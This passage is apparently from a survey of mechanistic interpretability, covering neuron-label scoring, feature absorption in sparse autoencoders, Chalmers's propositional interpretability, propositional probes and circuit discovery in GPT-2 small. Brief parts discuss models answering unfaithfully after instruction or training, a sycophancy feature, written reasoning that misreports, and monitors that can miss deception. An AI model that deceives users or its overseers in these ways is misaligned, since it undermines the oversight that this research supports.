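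Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen. The original score used ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is half wrong, but the error will affect the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts. If 0.1% of excerpts contain it, the chance of that is about 0.5%. A better labelling model wouldn't solve this, because the problem is the choice of excerpts.

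Huang and colleagues also found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their labels to the output. They tested this in a patching experiment with prompts that differed in the labelled concept, such as the year in "The year after 2000 is".

### Several descriptions for one unit

Some labels may be poor because one label has to cover several unrelated meanings. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning and has a language model label each cluster. It scores a label by the chance that the unit is more active on text written to fit that label than on ordinary text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

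On neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five labels scored 0.85 on average, against 0.64 for Bills and colleagues' single labels. This comparison slightly favors PRISM because it uses the best of five labels, and the average over all five was only 0.65. A fairer baseline is the best of five labels taken at random from other neurons, which also scored 0.65. PRISM's higher score suggests that the clusters capture something about each neuron.

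PRISM did much worse on autoencoder features. Its best labels scored 0.57 and 0.54 on features from two models, barely better than guessing. This seems to conflict with Templeton and colleagues' finding that features are easier to label than neurons. The two studies used different models, autoencoders and scores, so neither refutes the other. PRISM's scores may be low because it ranks excerpts of about 500 tokens by their average activation, which may work badly for a feature that is active on only a few tokens.

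*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions per neuron vary. One language model writes a broad hypothesis from the examples that activate the neuron most strongly, another breaks it into separate conditions, and a third groups conditions with similar meanings. A fourth rewrites each group's description over about five rounds, using the scores of earlier attempts as feedback. The rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66 depending on the model and layer.

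PRISM gave neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 8B about five descriptions on average, and neurons in two smaller models between two and three. These counts are hard to interpret because they depend on how finely PRISM groups the conditions. It always makes five clusters and treats similar labels as a sign of a single concept. Several descriptions can predict a neuron's activity better than one without showing how many concepts the neuron represents.

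### Feature splitting and absorption

Features can leave out something important, which even perfect labels wouldn't fix. This can happen because the features depend on the size of the dictionary. For example, a small dictionary may have one feature for punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate features for commas, periods and question marks. Researchers call this feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that the larger dictionary may then have no feature for punctuation in general, even if that is the category that matters to the model's behaviour.

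In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting with the first letters of words, because the right answer is known for every word. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained linear probes to read the letter from its activations. They then looked in published autoencoders for the model to find features that also detected the first letter. In one autoencoder, the letter L had split into a lowercase feature and an uppercase feature. Chanin and colleagues consider this harmless, since both features are easy to identify and either way of dividing the letter might be useful.

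Chanin and colleagues also found a more troubling problem in another autoencoder, where one feature seemed to stand for "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", although the probe could detect the S and the model could spell the word. A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Removing that feature's contribution damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other feature's. But when they first took the probe's "starts with S" direction out of the "short" feature, removing the rest had no significant effect. The "short" feature was supplying the first-letter information that the "starts with S" feature supplied for other words, which they call feature absorption.

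The sparsity penalty causes this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word "short", where s and t are orthogonal unit vectors. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so its activation is s + t.

| Features in the dictionary | Active on "short" | Penalty for "short" | Penalty for other S words |
|---|---|---|---|
| s and t | 2 features | 2λ | λ |
| s and s + t | 1 feature | 1.41λ | λ |

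The direction s + t has length √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries rebuild every word exactly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty if the "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short". The same penalty favored combining neurons 12 and 40 into one storm feature. That combination seemed sensible, but this one leaves a gap in "starts with S", a concept that the model uses.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the explanation with an autoencoder trained on four artificial features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in larger or sparser ones. None of the published autoencoders had features that identified first letters as well as the linear probes did.

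A feature's strongest examples would not reveal such gaps. Someone who used a "deception" feature as an alarm might see only convincing examples of deception and never learn which kinds it misses. Chanin and colleagues could find the gaps only because they had a probe for a concept chosen in advance, which limits how far sparse autoencoders can be used without such probes.

The word "absorption" has more than one meaning. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, also use it for the reverse case, where a general feature replaces specific ones, such as a "fruit" feature that takes the place of features for apples, bananas and pears. Suppose that k fruits are present at once, and that each fruit's direction is the shared "fruit" direction plus a part of length α that is unique to it. Suppose also that each active feature costs λ, whatever its strength. Separate features rebuild the activation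 exactly at a cost of λk. A single "fruit" feature costs λ, but leaves an error of α²k. The single feature is therefore at least as cheap when

λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

If α is 0.5, λ must be at least 0.5 for two fruits and about 0.31 for five, so a general feature replaces specific features more easily when more of the specific ones are present together. The formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 simulated settings. In real autoencoders for a small language model, Zhang and colleagues found that the balance between general and specific directions followed the predicted order, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers. They calculated these correlations on groups of words they had not used to develop the measure.

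### Later designs

The best-known response to absorption is the Matryoshka autoencoder. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 65,536 features in which the first 2,048 must also rebuild the activations on their own, as must the first 6,144, and so on through five levels. The loss adds up the errors at all five levels. If a "starts with S" feature in the first level were inactive on "short", and the "short" feature came in a later level, the first level would rebuild "short" badly and the loss would rise.

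They compared it with a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active features per token on average in both.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

The tradeoff was slightly worse reconstruction and about 50% more training time. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption comes from the training objective and is not a fundamental limit of the method.

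Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, reply that the design replaces some of the absorption with a different fault, which they call hedging. When a dictionary is too small to give every concept its own feature, the reconstruction error falls if a feature includes a bit of other concepts that tend to occur with its own. In their simplest test, they trained an autoencoder with only one feature on data containing two concepts, one of which appeared only when the other did. The feature learned the more common concept mixed with the rarer one at about a quarter of the strength. Increasing the sparsity penalty didn't help, because the mixture was active no more often than the pure concept would have been.

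Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, and hedging gets worse as they shrink, so no dictionary size avoids both. The inner levels of a Matryoshka autoencoder are small dictionaries, so they are especially prone to hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso improved the design by changing how much each level counts in the loss, but both problems remained.

Other designs act on different parts of the autoencoder. OrtSAE penalises decoder directions for being too similar. *C²R* (2026) penalises redundant activations directly, on the grounds that absorption shows up in which features are active. But much of the evidence that such designs reduce absorption comes from tests on the first letters of words, which are simple concepts with clear answers. *Tree SAE* (2026), which builds a hierarchy into the dictionary, still uses first letters to measure splitting and absorption. *Subspace-Aware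 Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts, which should better show whether the improvements carry over to the concepts people care about.

### What the method assumes

The main advantage of discovering features first is that the search doesn't depend on a list of concepts chosen in advance. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found a feature active on the names of functions that add numbers. It is even active on a function that only calls another function that adds, but not on one that calls a function that multiplies. Someone listing concepts to probe probably wouldn't have included this one.

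Standard sparse autoencoders require researchers to assume that concepts are directions that add together and that few are active at a time. Researchers also still have to name the resulting features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out that only the reconstruction term in the loss is directly tied to the model's behaviour. The sparsity term reflects an expectation about what good features look like, and absorption shows that a dictionary can become sparser by describing the model less accurately.

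Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat such assumptions as claims about how concepts generate activations, and ask when they leave only one answer. They illustrate the problem of having too few assumptions with a small example. Suppose a layer has just two possible activations, u and v, and each occurs half of the time. One explanation is that there are two equally common concepts, one of which always produces u and the other v. Another is that one concept is present three-quarters of the time and produces u in two-thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while a second concept is present the remaining quarter of the time and always produces v. Both explanations predict u and v half of the time each, so collecting more activations could never decide between them. Yet they disagree about which concept is present when v occurs. Under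 the first explanation it is certain, while under the second either concept is equally likely.

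## Interpreting a model by its beliefs and goals

Even a perfect list of the concepts active in a network would not show how they fit together. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", as Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal, or one that is only supposing it to work out what would follow.

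The philosopher of mind Chalmers wants researchers to describe networks by their propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and goals, which he calls propositional interpretability. Probes and sparse autoencoders mostly give what he calls conceptual interpretability, which identifies only concepts, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

People explain each other's behavior by attitudes such as beliefs and desires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Jay, who wants to avoid Sally and has heard that she will be at a party. Anyone who knows this can predict that Jay won't go. It would also be useful to know the attitudes of AI systems that act on their own. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) suggests that such a system's trustworthiness seems to depend on whether it has the beliefs and desires of a trustworthy system.

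### Active, stored and generalized attitudes

Belief and desire are the standard examples of attitudes, which also include intending and supposing. Both belief and desire have numerical versions. Credence is the numerical version of belief, and someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain thinks there is a one in four chance of it. Utility is the numerical version of desire, and measures roughly how much someone prefers one outcome to another.

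Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which are usually inactive but can become active. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, but only dispositionally. Chalmers expects a neural network's occurrent attitudes to be in its activations and its dispositional ones in its weights. The ferry model's weights might hold the information that the ship doesn't sail in a gale, although no activation represents this until a passenger asks about the wind.

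Whether a network can have beliefs is controversial and depends on the theory of belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that if beliefs and desires are dispositions to behave in certain ways, or whatever best explains a system's behaviour, then AI agents built on language models have them. But if desire requires pleasure, a system without conscious experience would seem to have no desires.

Chalmers avoids this dispute with what he calls generalized propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70, even if it doesn't believe anything. A mouse's internal map of its surroundings also qualifies as content because it can be accurate or inaccurate, even if it doesn't resemble a sentence. Chalmers accepts that "belief" and "desire" may be too crude for AI systems and that researchers may need to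 design more precise categories.

### The thought log

Chalmers's main challenge to researchers is to build a thought log, a running record of a system's attitudes. The logging system would take the computational facts about a network and produce a list of attitudes. His example, lightly reworded here, is a system playing chess.

| Attitude | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | The system wins this game |
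| Judgement, with credence 0.8 | Moving the queen to f8 will win |
| Goal | The system moves the queen to f8 |
| Action | The system moves the queen to f8 |

A log for the ferry model could show whether the model treats "the evening ferry is cancelled" as true or is only supposing it for a passenger's story. An ideal log would also record which earlier attitudes led to each attitude (Chalmers calls this reason logging) and which internal parts were responsible for it (mechanism logging).

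A complete log may be impossible because each belief arguably brings endless others with it. Anyone who believes that the evening ferry is cancelled arguably also believes, dispositionally, that either the ferry is cancelled or the moon is made of cheese. Chalmers suggests recording only occurrent attitudes, only the most significant ones, or only those that match a query. He expects the project to take decades.

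### Information and use

To write such a log, researchers need a way to infer attitudes from numbers. In 1974, the philosopher David Lewis described the similar task of working out a man's beliefs, desires and meanings from all the physical facts about him. Donald Davidson's 1973 version allowed only facts about behaviour. Chalmers's version starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment.

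Philosophers have many theories of what gives a mental state its content, and Chalmers finds two principles in most of them. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. For example, some neurons in the visual system represent edges at a certain angle because they fire when such edges are present. Researchers rely on this principle when they interpret a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it. According to the use principle, a state represents roughly what the processing and behaviour it causes are directed at. If increasing a unit's activation makes a model talk about cats, that is some evidence that the unit represents cats.

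In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain that philosophers disagree about what it takes for a state to carry information. Fred Dretske held that a state carries information about something only if that thing is certain given the state and suitable background conditions. Others require only that the state make it more likely.

The information principle also doesn't specify which conditions are relevant. Suppose every storm in the ferry model's training data came with high waves, but the company now uses the model in a sheltered harbour where storms leave the water flat. If a unit responds to descriptions of storms, its activity correlated with high waves during training but no longer does. "High waves" is therefore still a candidate for the unit's content under theories that rely on the learning environment, but not under those that rely on the current one. Chalmers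 adds that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, which don't affect a system's inputs the way an edge does.

Use works better for abstract concepts but often leaves several interpretations open. One version of the principle is that, roughly, a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. Different combinations of beliefs and desires can therefore explain the same behavior. If the ferry model replies that the evening sailing is cancelled, it might believe this and want to inform passengers, or it might believe that the ship will sail and want to keep passengers away. Both interpretations predict the same reply. Information could help decide between them, for example if one of the model's internal states closely tracks which sailings actually go ahead.

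For such reasons, Chalmers expects a theory of content to need both principles. With a complete theory and full knowledge of a network, researchers could in principle work out its attitudes, although some facts about what a program will eventually do may be impossible to compute. Propositional interpretability aims to answer many safety questions directly, such as whether a model wants an outcome or merely expects it, but it depends on a theory that does not yet exist. Chalmers thinks partial theories, limited to certain systems or attitudes, should be possible, and that AI will be a good place to test them.

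### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find where a model holds a fact. It is a form of patching that uses a damaged version of the same prompt instead of a second prompt. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model answers "Paris". The researchers corrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gives this answer, then put back the original activations at different layers to see which ones restore it.

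The last layer matters because it comes just before the output, but restoring certain activations in a middle layer also brings back the answer "Paris", which suggests that this layer is important for the fact. Researchers can then adjust the layer's weights until the model answers "Rome". The edited model also gives some related answers that fit the change, such as advising people who want to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome.

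Chalmers counts this as propositional interpretability, but notes that it relies almost entirely on use, since the activations count as representing the fact because of their effect on the output. The edits are also fragile. The model handles "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, and after an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the prompt "Rome has a tower called" does not produce "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would presumably accept the fact from either direction, so the edit may change a link between words rather than a belief. The method also tests one fact at a time, which somebody has to think of first, and it doesn't currently cover goals or probabilities.

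### Probes for small worlds

Probes rely mainly on information, and researchers can train them on whole propositions instead of single concepts. This requires knowing which propositions are true, which is easiest in a small artificial world such as the Othello board. Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas had already tried two other worlds in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), one with beakers of coloured liquid and the other a text adventure with objects such as keys and chests.

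The text about the beakers first states what each one contains, then describes changes. The researchers wrote a short sentence for every possible state of a beaker, giving its amount and colour, and encoded the sentence with the same type of language model. They also averaged the activations on the words in the text that stated the beaker's original contents. The probe compared this average with each encoded sentence and chose the best match as the beaker's final state. Because only one state can be correct, the probe had to choose among competing propositions rather than judge each one alone.

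Chalmers says that the success of these probes tends to suggest that the network represents the propositions. But a model may carry information about a small world without using it. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested models by their predictions instead of with probes, got different results, and concluded that the models were either not capturing the state of the world or not using it.

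A network also may not keep the whole state in one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts about objects in seven boxes and found that Llama 3.1 70B does not encode the overall state of the boxes in the final token's residual stream. The paper also warns that scores on this task can be misleadingly high. If an object is in one of the seven boxes, a probe that always answers "not in this box" is right six times out of seven.

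### Propositional probes

Training a separate probe for each proposition soon becomes impractical, because even a few names and countries combine into many propositions. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) instead builds propositions from their parts, using Tulu-2-13B, a version of the language model Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. The method works as follows on the input "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Japan."

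1. A name probe checks every token in a middle layer. It has one direction for each of 60 names and picks the name whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation. If every dot product is below a threshold, it reports no name.
2. A country probe does the same for 16 countries.
3. For each country, the method measures how strongly its activation is linked to each name's activation, and pairs the country with the name that has the strongest link.
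4. It writes out LivesIn(Greg, Italy) and LivesIn(Laura, Japan).

The third step depends on an earlier finding by Feng and Steinhardt that an activation contains two parts added together. One stands for the word itself, and the other shows which words belong together in this text:

activation for "Greg" = part for the name Greg + binding part for the first pair

activation for "Italy" = part for the country Italy + binding part for the first pair

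The binding parts lie in a small set of dimensions called the binding subspace. The link between two tokens is the dot product of their activations within that subspace, with more weight on the dimensions that matter most for binding. In an invented example, suppose the subspace has two equally weighted dimensions and the binding parts are (2, 1) for Greg, (−1, 2) for Laura, (3, 1) for Italy and (−2, 1) for Japan.

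| | Italy | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Greg | 6 + 1 = 7 | −4 + 1 = −3 |
| Laura | −3 + 2 = −1 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

Italy has its strongest link with Greg, and Japan with Laura.

To find the real subspace, Feng and colleagues first erased the binding. They moved the two names' binding parts to the midpoint between them, and did the same for the countries. The model then had to guess who lived where, so the right answer had a probability of about 0.5. Next they measured how the probability changed when they nudged a name's activation in one direction and a country's activation in another. If F(x, y) is the average probability of the right answer after nudges x and y, the matrix of second derivatives

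H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF

records how much each pair of directions helps when nudged together. The 50 most important dimensions, out of 5,120, were enough to capture binding.

They tested this by taking texts about three people and swapping two people's activations within the subspace, leaving everything outside it unchanged. The model then gave each of the two people the other's country. Swapping random subspaces either left the binding unchanged or changed the names too. Since the subspace affects the model's answers, this is evidence that the model uses the information in it, as well as evidence that the information is there.

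### How well the probes did

The test passages described two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food, so there were six propositions to recover. Feng and colleagues trained the probes on texts made from a simple template. Another language model rewrote these texts as short stories and translated the stories into Spanish. For comparison, the researchers asked Tulu itself questions such as "What is the occupation of John?"

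The overlap score below is the number of propositions in both the recovered list and the true one, divided by the number in at least one of them. A recovered list with five correct propositions, one wrong one and one missing scores 5/7, or 0.71. The exact score is the share of passages for which the recovered list matches the true one completely.

| Passages | Probes, overlap | Questions, overlap | Probes, exact | Questions, exact |
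|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% | 100% |
| Stories | 0.90 | 0.98 | 55% | 93% |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 | 26% | 40% |
| Stories, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 0.90 | 0.48 | 55% | 4% |
| Stories in Spanish, after training to answer wrongly | 0.68 | 0.00 | 9% | 0% |

When nothing interferes with the model's answers, asking it usually works better than probing, but the probes are more useful when its answers are unreliable. Instructing the model to answer the opposite hardly affected the probes, and they still recovered many propositions after training had made all the model's Spanish answers wrong. Feng and colleagues conclude that language models often represent a text faithfully even when they answer unfaithfully. Replacing the binding subspace with a random one reduced the overlap on template texts to 0.33 and the exact score to zero, so the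 binding step contributes a lot.

That conclusion holds better in some cases than in others. In texts that gave people jobs and genders, the probes were less biased by stereotypes than the model's answers, but still biased. Stereotypes therefore seem to affect how the model links words, not only its answers. With three people in a text, the measure of binding didn't clearly separate the second from the third. Word order also mattered. When a text introduced two people and then gave the second person's country before the first person's, the probes got the whole list right only 44% of the time, compared with 25% for random pairing. Requiring each person to have a different country raised this to 76%.

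The probes also leave open much of what Chalmers wants to know. The method assigns the relation "lives in" because the value is a country, rather than reading the relation from the activations. It also pairs every country it finds with some name and has no way to output "not". Given only "Greg doesn't live in Italy", it would output LivesIn(Greg, Italy) if it detected both words, which is the same kind of problem as with "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". Many of the test passages were stories, so the probes recover what is true in a story without showing whether the model believes it or only supposes it.

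### Later work on binding

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes another binding subspace. Its position in the activations changes between texts, but its structure stays much the same when the researchers shuffle the text or remove parts of it. In the earlier test with jobs and genders, this subspace could also link a CEO to "female" when the text described the CEO as female.

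Matching the two words is enough to recover the meaning of Feng and colleagues' propositions, such as "Greg lives in Italy", because Italy can't live in Greg. It isn't enough for "the model plans to deceive the user", because the user could also plan to deceive the model. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on sentences with reversible roles, such as a doctor treating a nurse or a nurse treating a doctor. They varied the word order and grammar so that a probe couldn't rely on which person was mentioned first.

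They tested whether the roles are present in the "verbalizable workspace", a small part of the residual stream that another group had proposed reading as words to monitor a model's unspoken thoughts. Linear probes identified the roles 98–99% of the time from the whole residual stream, but only 57–59% of the time from the workspace alone. This was slightly worse than from a random part of the stream of the same size, and guessing would give 50%. A monitor that reads only the workspace could therefore detect the concepts "model", "user" and "deceive" without being able to identify who is deceiving whom.

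The high scores for the whole stream also call for caution, because the probes may have learned something specific to each pair of people, such as doctor and nurse, rather than a general representation of who acts. When Dawlah and colleagues trained a probe on two pairs and tested it on a third, its accuracy was 59–64% at the person's own word but fell to 28%, below chance, at the end of the sentence. The workspace also matters in at least one of the three models, where removing its most active directions cut accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

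### Goals are harder to find

None of these methods identifies goals. Probes need examples with known answers, and Chalmers notes that it isn't obvious where researchers would get independent information about a model's goals. A researcher can check whether Greg lives in Italy by reading the text, but has no similar way to check the ferry model's goals.

Sparse autoencoders don't require anyone to list the possibilities in advance. Chalmers suggests using them to log the active concepts at each token, then combining them with something like the binding probes. But an active feature need not be a concept. The "sycophancy" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model flatters someone, and people can flatter without thinking about flattery. The feature might stand for a goal of flattering the user, or it might reflect a tendency in the model's behaviour that the model doesn't represent.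 A model's written reasoning comes in whole sentences and sometimes states goals, but it can misreport or omit what led to an answer.

Goldstein and Levinstein make a related distinction between representing the world and having a full psychology of beliefs and desires. They argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation:

- Their internal states carry information about the world.
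- Those states affect the model's behaviour.
- The model reasons with them in familiar ways.
- Their structure matches the structure of what they represent.
- They come from a process of selection, in this case training.

But beliefs and desires also require stable tendencies to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence that models have them suggestive but inconclusive, even in games, where it is strongest. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the usual approach as looking inside a model for states that could constitute its attitudes, and holds that researchers also need evidence about the model's behaviour.

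Behaviour can be hard to interpret too, because a model's answer may depend on the question's wording. Chalmers compares this with people who are somewhere between believing and not believing something. He would say that a model which always gives the same wrong answer has a false belief, while one whose answer changes with the wording makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief.

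### Propositions may not be the natural units

Some critics doubt that a network organises its computation around propositions. Much of what goes on in people's minds, such as imagining a picnic table, doesn't obviously consist of propositions either, although one can describe it that way. We might then learn more from a log about how people like to describe minds than about how the network works.

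Chalmers replies that a system can have propositional attitudes without any part of its design corresponding to them, and that people may be such systems. He accepts that a description of the algorithm will often predict behaviour better, but he considers attitudes useful because people can understand them, and because they provide reasons and capture patterns that would be hard to see in a list of calculations. On this view, a log need not reveal a network's real parts. People would instead judge it by how well it helps them explain and predict what the model does, and nobody can test that properly until a log exists.

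### The same belief from different mechanisms

We can ascribe the same belief to two networks that work differently. Suppose two ferry models both answer yes to "Is the morning or the evening sailing cancelled?" One has stored the answer to this exact question, while the other has stored only that the evening sailing is cancelled and infers the answer from that. In Chalmers's terms, both dispositionally believe that one of the sailings is cancelled.

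Suppose that the morning sailing was always running, and that a researcher edits each model so that it treats the evening sailing as running too. The second model will answer no, but the first may keep answering yes from its stored entry. A log that recorded the same belief for both models would have left out a difference that matters for predicting their answers.

One possible remedy is to log only occurrent attitudes, since the second model has to activate its belief about the evening sailing before it answers. Another is to count a dispositional belief only if the model can activate it with little computation, though researchers would have to choose the limit. Chalmers's mechanism logging would record the difference directly. But if researchers need the mechanism to predict what a model will do, it is less clear how much the ascribed belief adds.

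### Content that depends on the surroundings

According to externalism, which is part of the most popular theories of content, what a state represents depends partly on the world around the system. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its oceans is a different substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. A person on Earth who thinks about water is thinking about H₂O, while their exact double on the other planet is thinking about XYZ. If this is right, even complete knowledge of a network's weights and activations might not be enough to work out what it believes. If two identical copies of the ferry model worked in different harbours, "the evening ferry is cancelled" would be about a different ship in each.

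Chalmers offers several responses. The log could take facts about the environment as input, although it may be hard to know in advance which facts matter. It could instead record only narrow content, which depends on nothing outside the system. Or it could replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". He thinks this would usually lose little explanatory power. For the ferry model, "the evening ferry from this harbour" would explain both copies' replies equally well, but anyone checking whether the model's belief was true would still need to know which harbour it was in.

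## Explaining behaviour by circuits

The two ferry models that shared a belief gave different answers after the same edit, because one had stored its answer and the other inferred it. Researchers who study circuits look for this kind of difference. They assume that a component's meaning depends on its part in a computation, and that the way to test a proposed meaning is to change the component and check whether the rest of the network responds as predicted. If the sum of neurons 12 and 40 stands for the height of the waves, then setting it to the value it has for a message about calm water should make the model reply that the ferry will sail, even if the message mentions a storm. A correlation between the sum and the height of the waves wouldn't be enough evidence.

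### Circuits and circuit error

Circuit researchers treat a network as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry one component's output to another. They choose how large the nodes are, from whole attention heads and MLP blocks down to single neurons. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a subgraph with at least one path from the input to the output.

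Almost any part of a network could meet that definition, so the claim that a circuit explains a behaviour rests on a further test. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and compare what is left with the full model:

circuit error = 1 − (inputs with the same output from circuit and model) / (all inputs tested)

If a circuit in the ferry model gives the model's own reply to 188 of 200 messages, its error is 0.06. The standard is the model's reply and not the right one, so a good circuit also reproduces the model's mistakes. A finer measure, the KL divergence, compares the probabilities that the model (p) and the circuit (q) give to every possible next token t:

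KL = sum over all t of p(t) × log(p(t) / q(t))

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Both measures depend on which connections the test keeps. Some tests keep only the chosen connections, while others keep every outgoing connection from a chosen component. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that the extra connections could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

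### Finding the indirect object in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the best-known circuit in a language model in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They compared the two names' logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities, and found that the right name's was higher in 99.3% of such sentences. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

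A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. To see whether the model does something like this, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that affect the two logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They used path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes and so separates its direct effect on a later component from its effects through other heads.

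The ablation replaced a head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three different names. This removes the information that one name occurs twice but keeps the information about grammar. An average over the original sentences would have kept both, because they all repeat a name.

The resulting circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. Each head divides its attention among the tokens so far and copies information from each token in proportion to that token's share. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large share.

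| Group | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal its position |
| Induction heads | Give a similar signal by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | Pass the signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name movers away from "John" |
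| Name mover heads | At the end of the sentence, attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Attend to names too, but make them less probable |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues tested some of these labels separately. If the three name movers copy names, they should do it for names in general. Given a name, these heads placed it among their top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

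The induction heads were already known from other work. When a text contains A followed by B and then A again, they raise the probability of B. In this circuit, they instead help signal where the first "John" was. A researcher who had labelled them by their usual function would have got their role here wrong, so a label from one circuit may not apply in another.

### The backup heads

To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated the three they had found, all at once. This should have broken the circuit, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads made up for most of the loss. Before the ablation, four of these heads had behaved much like name movers, while the other four had done various things, including copying the wrong name. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during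 training and so favours networks with backups. Because other heads can compensate, a small drop after an ablation doesn't show that the ablated component was unimportant.

Backup heads also make it hard to tell when a circuit is complete. The 26 heads alone achieved 87% of the model's logit difference, a shortfall of 0.46. A simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative heads was within 0.1 of the model. Agreement with the model therefore can't be the only test, and Wang and colleagues added another. If F is the average logit difference, then for any set K of heads in the circuit, this number should be small:

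incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small was complete by knocking out the same set of components, K, in both the circuit and the full model, then comparing the resulting logit differences. The gap was small when K was a random set or a whole group of heads with the same role. When they searched for the worst possible K, however, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the model must have had other ways of doing the task that the circuit lacked. The circuit also includes the MLP blocks without explaining what they do. Ablating all of them after the first layer left the model unable to do the task, and Wang and colleagues did not work out why.

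The account led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding a repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence in the middle about Mary having a good day, so that both names occurred twice. The model then rated "John", the wrong answer, as more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

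### Pruning edges automatically

This kind of search takes a lot of work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated part of it. The researcher still chooses the behaviour, the size of the nodes, and two sets of prompts, one that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that doesn't. The algorithm, called ACDC, then does the following.

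1. Start at the output node, with every edge in the network in place.
2. Take one edge that leads into the node and replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the node's other edges, then for earlier nodes, until none are left.

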